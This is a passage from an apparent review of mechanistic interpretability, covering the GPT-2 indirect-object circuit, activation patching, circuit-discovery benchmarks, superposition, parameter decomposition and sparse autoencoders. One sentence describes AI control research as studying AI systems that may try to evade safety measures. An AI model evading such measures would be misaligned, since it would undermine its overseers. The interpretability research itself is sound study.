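2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this record from the second "John". They pass it to the name mover heads in a form that makes those heads pay less attention to "John".
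3. The name mover heads look back over the names. With "John" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.
4. Negative name mover heads push against the answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these help the model avoid being too confident when it is wrong.

The seventh class, backup name mover heads, was a surprise. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, performance fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over their function. This makes it harder to find a circuit by disabling components, since a component can be important in normal use and still appear unnecessary.

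The main test behind these claims is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one sentence but replaces a chosen component's activations with its activations on another sentence, called the counterfactual input. If the output changes, the component was carrying information that affected it. Some researchers also use the term for setting activations to zero or adding noise. The advantage of using activations from a second sentence is that they are values the component can actually produce.

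For the example, the second sentence might be "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name appears twice, so there is no reason to rule one out. Wang and colleagues tracked the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 on ordinary sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

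They also introduced a narrower version, path patching, which changes only what one component sends to another. When they patched the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers began attending to "John" again and the logit difference fell. Another experiment tested what the duplicate token and induction heads passed on. Changing their information about the position of the first "John" did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing only the name did less than 8% as much. The heads were evidently passing on the position rather than the name.

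Wang and colleagues then judged the circuit by three criteria.

- Faithfulness asks whether the circuit can do the task alone. With the heads outside it fixed at average values, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.
- Completeness asks whether the circuit still behaves like the model after the same heads are missing from both. It passed with random sets of heads, but a search for difficult cases found sets where the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original effect.
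- Minimality asks whether every head is needed. Each one made a difference of at least 1% in some setting, which is a low bar.

Faithfulness is easy to satisfy. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit, even though it was less complete. The analysis left the MLP layers in place without explaining them, and the model could not do the task when the researchers disabled every MLP after the first. Calling the circuit complete would therefore be too strong, and Wang and colleagues did not do so.

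The explanation led to a successful prediction. If the model detects repeated names, a sentence that repeats both names should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model rate the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

The circuit is also not the only way to solve the task. Other researchers trained a one-layer model with just two attention heads to perfect accuracy on a symbolic version of it. Much of the complexity of the 26 heads must come from GPT-2 small and its training, so the circuit may not help much in predicting how another model solves the task.

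### Causal scrubbing and automatic discovery

Wang and colleagues had designed many of their tests specifically for this circuit. Redwood's causal scrubbing, also from late 2022, was meant to be a general procedure. The researcher first writes down exactly what each component is supposed to compute, which implies that certain inputs are interchangeable. For example, if a head only encodes the position of the first "John", replacing its activations with those from any sentence where a repeated name first appears in the same position should not affect performance. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements throughout the network at once and measures how much performance remains. A large drop means that the hypothesis is incomplete.

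The full procedure has not become the standard test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) does not include it among the methods it compares, but cites Redwood's work for the practice of replacing activations with ones from another real input, which it uses in all its tests. Later work adopted the most useful part, and there was no clear moment when researchers gave up on the rest.

Redwood itself moved to another subject. By 2025 Arb Research listed it, along with co-founder Buck Shlegeris, under "control", the study of how to get useful work from an AI system that may be trying to evade safety measures. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, a web guide to the area, records that Arthur Conmy, one of the circuit's discoverers, had gone to Google DeepMind, Alexandre Variengien to the organisation EffiSciences, and Kevin Wang to Harvard as a student. These listings show that the team dispersed,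 but not whether Redwood decided to drop circuits or gradually drifted away from them as people left.

Finding circuits could also be slow. In March 2024, Anthropic still described the search for circuits in language models as potentially labour-intensive. Conmy and others had published a method called Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) the year before. ACDC treats the model as a network of connections and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it patches in the value from a counterfactual input, and it deletes the connection if the output changes by less than a threshold chosen by the researcher. The remaining connections form the circuit.

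Testing connections one at a time is slow in a large model. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects together using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. If a component has activation a on the original input and a′ on the counterfactual, and m is the logit difference, then

effect of patching ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a.

This is only a straight-line approximation, and often a poor one. A refinement called integrated gradients takes the gradient at several points between the two inputs. Faster methods of this kind have largely overtaken ACDC, although *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still presented ACDC as a current tool in July 2026. The same review recommends TransformerLens, a free software library by Nanda that makes these experiments much easier to start by letting researchers read and change a model's activations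 as it runs.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in April 2025 to give researchers a fair way to compare the many available methods. It has four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small and three newer ones, the largest being Llama-3.1 8B, with 8 billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, so they could check the methods against a right answer. Part of the test data is private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

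One half of the benchmark is about finding circuits. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with every component patched. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Because larger circuits usually score higher, the benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It then reports two numbers. One is the area under the curve, which rewards finding parts that help with the task. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which rewards matching the model, including the parts that hurt.

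Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average. On the second measure, where 0 is perfect, randomly chosen circuits scored around 0.7. The best methods scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on indirect object identification for all four models, but the best score for Llama on the harder science questions was 0.18.

Exact patching did worse than expected, given that the fast methods only approximate it. It had the best score on GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (0.02), but on Qwen-2.5 0.5B it scored 0.49, far worse than a fast method's 0.01. It also did worse than chance at recovering the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they had to run exact patching on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are removed together. Backup heads are an example of this second problem.

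The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate result. For example, adding 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1 from the units, but adding 30 + 47 does not. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carried digit, copying the stored value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. A method whose training was guided by the researcher's hypothesis did best overall, but on this addition task it produced the expected answer only 54% of the time on average in Llama, and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons.

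Later in 2025 a workshop used the benchmark for an open competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports ten methods from four teams. The entries improved on the earlier results. One team combined several methods and raised the first measure on GPT-2 small from 1.85, the score of the best fast method, to 2.43. (Scores above 1 are possible because a circuit can leave out heads that push against the right answer.) But that team submitted results only for the two smallest models. With so few entrants, it is hard to argue that circuit-finding methods were crowded in 2025, though many circuit researchers may not have wanted to enter a competition.

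### Whether later circuits matched the one from 2022

In December 2024, Tan wrote in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* that the indirect object circuit "remains the most interesting circuit we've found in any language model" and called this "pretty damning". Tan, who was leaving the field, thought a successful approach would already have mapped many interesting circuits in open models with 7 billion parameters.

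People also found other circuits by hand. Bau Lab mentions at least four more papers, and one well-known example explains how GPT-2 small computes whether one number is greater than another. None seems to have replaced the 2022 circuit as the standard example. Mueller and colleagues describe its task as one of the most studied in the field, and *MIB*, the 2025 competition and new papers in 2026 still use it.

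The task's continued use is poor evidence that nothing better exists, because the task is also convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it for a study of GPT-2 small because the answer is a single token, the sentences are easy to vary, the model gets about 80% right, and earlier findings are available for comparison. Researchers who want to stay with GPT-2 small have few alternatives. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, the model got 92% of these sentences right but no more than 10% on any other task. The circuit's fame also makes it a bad test for AI systems that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main parts of the circuit and refers to published tutorials, while crediting the discovery to Anthropic.

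*MIB* meets part of Tan's demand, since it contains circuits for an 8-billion-parameter model on tasks that GPT-2 small cannot do. But these circuits are lists of important connections, and nobody has worked out what each part does, as Wang and colleagues did for their seven classes of head. A method can therefore score well on the benchmark without anyone understanding the result. Tan's charge holds up fairly well for circuits that people found and explained by hand. It is less convincing for circuits in general, because many researchers had turned from attention heads to circuits built from learned features, and Anthropic published its main results of that kind in March 2025, three months after Tan's essay.

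## Superposition and parameter decomposition

To build circuits out of features, researchers first have to find the features, and neurons that respond to several unrelated things make that hard. Superposition was the leading explanation for such neurons, but it was mostly speculation until September 2022, when *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely.

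### Squeezing many features into few dimensions

The network receives a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. It compresses them into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore the original list:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W is a matrix of weights, and its column W_i is the direction that represents feature i. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance I_i of each feature:

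L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)².

Elhage and colleagues invented the input data, so they knew which features existed. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The higher the sparsity, the less often two features appear in the same input.

Without the ReLU, the network never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions, so it represents only the most important ones, one per dimension. With the ReLU, it does the same at zero sparsity but represents more features as sparsity rises. Given five features and two dimensions, it starts by representing only the two most important features, at right angles to each other. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

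Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 360/5 = 72 degrees apart. Suppose each direction has length 1 and only the first feature is active, with a value of 1. The network reads off each feature as the cosine of the angle between its direction and the first, which gives

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero without changing the correct one. The two neighbours are still wrong by 0.31, an error called interference. A bias of −0.31 would remove it but would also reduce the correct output to 0.69. Longer directions can compensate for this. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the network outputs exactly 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, but it also outputs 0 for any feature with a value below 0.31. The trained networks have a slightly negative bias and slightly longer directions, which is a compromise between these errors.

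The network can confuse features when two are active together. The first and third directions are 144 degrees apart, and their sum points along the second, with length 0.62. The network therefore cannot distinguish features one and three at full strength from feature two at 0.62. Superposition is useful only if such collisions are rare enough. Two or more of the five features are active in about 8% of inputs at 90% sparsity, and in about 2% at 95% sparsity.

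Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. In the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension. A feature in an opposite pair gets 1/2, one in a triangle 2/3 and one in a tetrahedron 3/4. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at fractions like these.

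The neat shapes depend on the features being alike. When one of the five features became about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition would probably occur in real networks too, but were much less sure about the geometry. Researchers still use the model for other questions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained versions with 1,000 features to study why larger networks perform better.

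### The softmax linear unit

*Toy Models of Superposition* listed three ways to deal with the problem: train models that have no superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combine the two. Anthropic had already tried to reduce superposition during training. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), published that June, replaced the function that a language model's MLP layers apply to their neurons with

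SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting larger shares. If each neuron's activation is multiplied by its share, a single strongly active neuron keeps nearly all its value, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0). A feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Training therefore favors putting each feature on its own neuron.

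Used alone, the new function made models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller. Adding an extra LayerNorm, which rescales the activations, recovered the lost performance. To test whether the neurons were easier to interpret, some of the researchers looked at text that activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers and 50 billion parameters.

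The LayerNorm had also allowed superposition to return. It scaled up features that the new function had shrunk, so they still affected the output but were almost invisible in the activations the researchers examined. Elhage and colleagues took the loss and recovery of performance as circumstantial evidence that models use superposition. They later added a warning about their measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active.

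Few people followed this up, probably because of the weak result at 50 billion parameters and the doubts about the measure, though no one announced a reason. The method also requires training a new model from scratch, so it cannot be used to understand existing models. In its next major attempt, in 2023, Anthropic looked for features in an ordinary model after training. Some researchers still design architectures to be easier to interpret, for example by dividing layers into many tiny units, only a few of which are active at a time.

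### Why one problem led to two branches

Elhage and colleagues described finding the directions after training as "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem", although a massive one for large models. Researchers could therefore apply an existing technique to any trained model, one layer at a time. This work became research on sparse autoencoders, the research direction with the most papers and posts in the 2025 Shallow Review.

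The smaller branch studies how a network computes with features that overlap. In an early example from *Toy Models of Superposition*, networks learned to output the absolute value of each input. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious solution uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. When the inputs were sparse enough, networks with 40 neurons gave useful approximations for more than 40 features, with every neuron contributing to several of them.

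A list of features does not explain how a network's weights carry out a calculation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argued for splitting up the weights themselves. They also hoped to avoid feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks the same features into ever finer ones. For example, a transcoder trained to imitate a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix can always describe that layer with more and narrower features. If the pieces must add up to the original weights, there is much less freedom to keep adding more.

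Two of the people who made this argument, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, had helped start the larger branch. In December 2022, they and Beren Millidge published an early report on using SAEs to take features out of superposition.

### Splitting the weights of toy models

Braun and colleagues, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. APD starts with a set of components, each as large as the whole network, and trains them towards three goals.

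1. The components must add up to the network's original weights.
2. On each input, a few components must be enough to reproduce the output. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes, adds up the k highest-scoring ones, and trains this partial network to match the full one.
3. Each component must be simple, so APD penalises components that involve many directions or layers.

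The pentagon network was the first test. Its W has two rows and five columns, and the network needs a column only when the matching feature is active, so the correct decomposition has five components with one column each. Standard matrix factorisations can find at most two components, because W has only two rows. APD found all five, and they pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too short.

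In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons learned to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. Removing half the components at random did little harm if the ones for the active inputs were kept, but much more if they were not. Some components also computed part of a second function, more often when the neurons were spread over two layers. It is less clear what the test shows about superposition, because Braun and colleagues could not establish whether the network relied on sparse inputs in the way that superposition does, and a later post by Jai Bhagat and others concluded that it probably did not.

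APD needed too much memory for real models. Each component takes up as much memory as the original network, and in the worst case total memory grows with the square of the number of weights. The results also depended heavily on settings such as k, whose correct values nobody would know in advance for a real model.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, published a cheaper method (SPD) in June. It works as follows.

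1. Split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Such a piece reads its input along one direction and writes its output along one direction. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a full-sized component has about 2.4 million numbers and a rank-one piece has 3,840.
2. Train small helper networks to predict the importance g of each piece on each input, from 0 (the network can do without it) to 1 (the network needs it).
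3. Multiply each piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays as it is, while one with g = 0 may lose any amount of its strength.
4. Train the pieces and the helpers so that the output stays the same despite these random cuts, while a penalty pushes every g towards 0.
5. Throughout, train the pieces to add up to the original weights.

SPD also found the five columns of the pentagon network, with lengths correct to within about 1%. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an extra matrix that passes its two-dimensional input through unchanged. This matrix should add two pieces, for a total of seven, and SPD found exactly seven of non-negligible size, although it had room for many more. APD failed on this network. The result supports the claim about feature splitting, at least in a very simple case.

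SPD also contradicted one of APD's findings. APD had divided the output weights of the 50-neuron network into 100 components, one per function, but SPD treated them as a single block that the network uses on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's result is correct and that APD's came from a badly chosen k. They had not been sure of the correct answer beforehand, so even toy models do not always provide an independent check on a method's results.

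### From a small language model to parts of larger ones

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to decompose a whole language model. It split 24 weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into pieces, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 pieces remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text.

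Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) adds a stricter test to SPD. Suppose two pieces push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so they look unimportant, but removing either one alone changes the output. Random removals can miss harmful combinations like this when there are thousands of pieces, so VPD also searches for the removals that do the most damage and trains against them.

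The pieces reproduced the model only partly. With just the pieces that had any importance on a given input, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. An SAE with 16 million entries scored only 10% on the same measure, even though it replaced just one layer of GPT-4, but comparisons between such different models are rough. Protection against harmful cuts was also limited. After a 20-step search for such cuts, the damaged model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.8, where 0 means identical, but after 160 steps the divergence was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but a gap this large leaves considerable doubt about which pieces the model needs.

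VPD did better on attention layers, which have been hard to decompose with SAEs and transcoders. It found components that spread over several attention heads and had recognisable functions, such as attending to the previous token. The researchers also used these components to manually edit how the model predicts emotions. In MLP layers, VPD gave a better trade-off than transcoders between accuracy and the number of active components when each method was trained on its usual objective. This advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the objectives, although VPD still performed better on objectives it had not been trained on.

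Judging by its published dimensions, the helper network that predicts importance had grown to about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, moved to larger models in September 2026. They compared methods by decomposing one matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters. Their method, developed at the University of Florida, splits the weights into pieces while learning features from the activations, and uses each feature to switch one piece on or off. They argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions, and that activations help choose among them. They also split weights in several layers to retrace the indirect object identification circuit, and found pieces that matched known steps such as induction and S-inhibition.

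Cao and colleagues tested whether pieces had a clear meaning by showing a language model five text examples, four of which activated the same piece, and asking it to pick the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 62% of the time for their method and 20% for VPD, the rate expected from guessing. The comparison puts VPD at a disadvantage because Bushnaq and colleagues designed it to split a whole model at once. Cao and colleagues also dropped VPD's requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that the model still work when any combination of unused pieces is removed. They show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, so the most scalable work in the small branch has moved closer to the crowded one.

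### Why the smaller branch stayed small

Parameter decomposition has drawn less follow-up work than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly because it is newer, but that is probably not most of the reason. In October 2024, 22 months after the early SAE report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, Saphra and Wiegreffe cited eleven follow-ups from that year to a single SAE paper. Twenty months after APD, Cao and colleagues reviewed recent methods for finding mechanisms in weights and cited five papers, including APD itself. Neither list is complete, but the difference is large.

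A lack of public tools is the weakest explanation. Braun and colleagues released their code with APD, and SPD and VPD each came with a library. But newcomers had no ready-made decomposition of a popular model, whereas SAE researchers could download dictionaries that others had trained.

The compute that parameter decomposition requires explains why researchers used small models better than it explains why so few people worked on the method. A student has enough compute to decompose a toy network with 50 neurons, and APD and SPD left many questions open at that scale. The compute required may still have put off people who wanted results on models that others use.

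Parameter decomposition is also harder to learn than SAEs. An SAE user can get a reportable result by training a dictionary and looking at the text that activates each entry, but researchers in parameter decomposition still disagree about what counts as a correct answer. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an online guide for newcomers, covers the points its author found most confusing and raises the question of how to define a mechanism in practice.

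The branch also depended on very few people. Sharkey co-wrote all five papers that Cao and colleagues cited. Three of APD's five authors, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, had moved from Apollo to the interpretability company Goodfire by June 2025 and were still there when they published VPD. New researchers have joined mainly through these three's own projects. MATS, a research training programme, lists three of its fellows as co-authors of the VPD paper. Other researchers have applied SPD to part of GPT-2 small, and the Florida group has now built its own method. But if Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey changed subject, most of the work on parameter decomposition could stop.

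## The growth of sparse autoencoder research

Research on SAEs, the larger of the two branches, grew from a preliminary report in December 2022. By June 2024, researchers had built dictionaries with millions of entries for Claude and GPT-4. The basic method is simple enough to work through by hand.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder converts an activation vector x into a longer list f, which gives the strength of each dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. In the basic version,

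f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

and training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one entry. The first term of the loss L is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of all the strengths, where λ is a constant that the researcher chooses. If directions could have any length, doubling their lengths and halving the strengths would halve the penalty without changing the SAE's output. Researchers therefore usually fix the length of each direction at 1.

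Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three entries, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions with a bias of −0.1 for each, the decoder has no bias, and λ is 0.2. The activation vector is x = (2, 0.1).

1. The encoder multiplies x by each direction, which gives 2, 0.1 and −1.28.
2. The biases lower these to 1.9, 0 and −1.38.
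3. ReLU replaces the negative number with zero, so f = (1.9, 0, 0).
4. The decoder returns 1.9 × (1, 0) = (1.9, 0).
5. The reconstruction error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and the penalty is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, so the loss is 0.40.

The strengths (2, 0.1, 0) would reproduce x exactly, but their penalty is 0.42. Training therefore favours dropping the weak second entry and describing x with one entry, but it also favours understating that entry. The correct strength of 2 gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.40, for a total of 0.41. A slightly lower strength increases the error but reduces the penalty by more, so its total is lower. Researchers call this bias shrinkage, and several later designs were attempts to remove it.

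A real SAE has to learn its directions from millions or billions of activations, and researchers work out afterwards what the entries mean.

### From toy data to GPT-4

The idea behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is much older than 2023. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a researcher's retrospective, credits two teams with inventing them that year, but Bruno Olshausen and David Field published on sparse coding in the 1990s as a possible account of how the visual cortex works. Zeyu Yun and others had applied dictionary learning to a language model by 2021. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave people a new reason to try it.

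In Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (December 2022), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) first on synthetic data. They made the data by randomly combining known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and checked whether an SAE could recover them. It found nearly all of them, even when its dictionary had up to eight times as many entries as there were directions to find. This slightly surprised them, because they had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well with the wrong directions. Their results on a small language model looked different enough from the synthetic ones to need more experiments, but they published anyway so that others could start work in parallel.

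In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) reported results on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. GPT-4 described each dictionary entry from texts that activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict how strongly the entry would activate on other texts. The entry's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activation. SAE entries scored higher on average than directions from standard methods such as principal component analysis, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. Scores also varied a lot between entries, with the first five in one dictionary ranging from −0.11 to 0.57. Replacing the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text)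 from 25 to 40.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) followed on 4 October. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, but trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations and built dictionaries of up to 131,072 entries. They examined a few entries closely. One responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way. A second model, trained from a different random start, had an entry whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first. Bricken and colleagues said they had picked these examples because they were easy to analyse, so the figures are not typical.

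It was still unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, 256 times as many as the largest in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Some entries stood for quite abstract things, such as security flaws in code, and responded to the same idea in several languages and in images. Anthropic also briefly released a version of Claude with the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, which made it talk about the bridge constantly.

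The dictionary's size is a little misleading, because 65% of its entries were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 12 million entries were live. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into entries for deception or power-seeking, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself.

Sixteen days later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI released *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations, with only 7% of the entries dead. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead entries to model the error left by the live ones. Without such measures, up to 90% of entries died in their tests.

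Gao and colleagues also showed that the usual measure of SAE quality could greatly overstate it. The measure compares using an SAE's reconstruction with setting the activations to zero, which damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good. Their SAE scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

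### Why it became easy to join

Cunningham and colleagues could train one of their SAEs in under an hour on a single GPU, and they shared their code. A newcomer in late 2023 could therefore repeat a leading result on rented hardware. Several of the researchers worked outside the large companies, at the open research group EleutherAI or in the MATS training programme.

Everything else a newcomer needed appeared within a year. The dates below come from *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject.

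- October 2023: Neel Nanda's open-source replication of Anthropic's paper, 19 days after the original. Anthropic's own paper came with a browser for its features and an appendix of training advice.
- November 2023: programming exercises by Callum McDougall that run in a web browser.
- December 2023 and February 2024: ready-trained dictionaries from Sam Marks, and then from Joseph Bloom for every layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream.
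- March 2024: Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, and SAE-VIS, a tool for displaying them.
- July 2024: a list of more than 45 project ideas from Apollo Research, many of them about SAEs or closely related questions.

Many of the resulting projects were small enough for one person to finish. Individual authors on the forum looked for the state of an Othello board in a game-playing model, for "check" in a chess model, and for what successful YouTube thumbnails have in common. The index lists at least 17 posts from July 2024, though a few are announcements or reading lists.

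At the same time, work on larger models was moving out of reach. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) pointed out that SAEs take much more computing power to train than probes or steering vectors, and that the largest SAEs belonged to companies that did not release the underlying models. In August 2024 their team at Google DeepMind published more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions at different sparsity levels. These covered every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter one. Training them took more than 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (roughly 20 million gigabytes).

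Students could not have done this work themselves, but they could now download the result. *Llama Scope* (2024) provided SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B that October. In 2025 Google released Gemma Scope 2, which, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), covers the whole Gemma 3 family with SAEs and transcoders. The expensive work of training dictionaries therefore became concentrated in a few organisations, while almost anyone could analyse the existing ones.

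*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped* attributes much of the popularity of SAE research to Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers Nanda was mentoring. The publication record is consistent with this, since Nanda co-authored 12 of the papers from 2025 in Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, more than a quarter of the list. With one mentor involved in so many projects, that mentor's opinion of SAEs could influence a large part of the field.

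### Five designs in eight months

Researchers proposed new kinds of SAE at a rate that suggests crowding. The table shows the dates when five of the best-known designs appeared on LessWrong.

| Design | Date | Time since the last | Defect it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 25 April 2024 | – | Shrinkage |
| TopK | 6 June 2024 | 6 weeks | Shrinkage, and a penalty that was hard to tune |
| JumpReLU | 19 July 2024 | 6 weeks | Shrinkage, and TopK's fixed number of entries per token |
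| BatchTopK | 20 July 2024 | 1 day | TopK's fixed number of entries per token |
| Matryoshka | 14 December 2024 | 21 weeks | General entries with gaps in them |

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced the gated SAE in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. It uses one calculation to decide which entries are active and another to set their strengths, and penalises only the first. In the worked example, the first entry could then keep its full strength of 2. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active entries as standard SAEs to reconstruct activations equally well.

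TopK drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero, an idea that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey published in 2013. With k = 1, the example gives f = (2, 0, 0). The drawback is that every token gets the same number of nonzero entries, however simple or complicated it is.

JumpReLU gives each entry a learned threshold, leaves strengths above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero, so the number of active entries can vary. BatchTopK gets the same flexibility by choosing the largest strengths across a batch of tokens. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) reported that JumpReLU reconstructed activations of Gemma 2 9B better than gated and TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. But their earlier paper on gated SAEs had already shown that a gated SAE with shared weights is mathematically the same as a one-layer encoder with a JumpReLU function,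 so the new part was a more direct way to train it.

Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, feature absorption. Since every pig is a mammal, an SAE can represent a pig with one active entry instead of two by learning one entry for "pig" and another for "mammal, except pigs". The second then looks like a general entry for mammals but fails to activate on some of them for no obvious reason. A Matryoshka SAE consists of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activations by itself. The smallest has too few entries to give pigs their own, so its general entries are less likely to have such exceptions.

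Three pairs of posts appeared only days apart. ProLU, another replacement for ReLU, appeared two days before the gated SAE, and BatchTopK appeared a day after JumpReLU. Noa Nabeshima's post on Matryoshka SAEs came five days before a second post on the same idea, and Nabeshima and Bart Bussmann later published a joint paper under the second post's title. A few days is too little time to copy an idea, train the SAEs and write up the results, so different people were probably working on the same defects at the same time.

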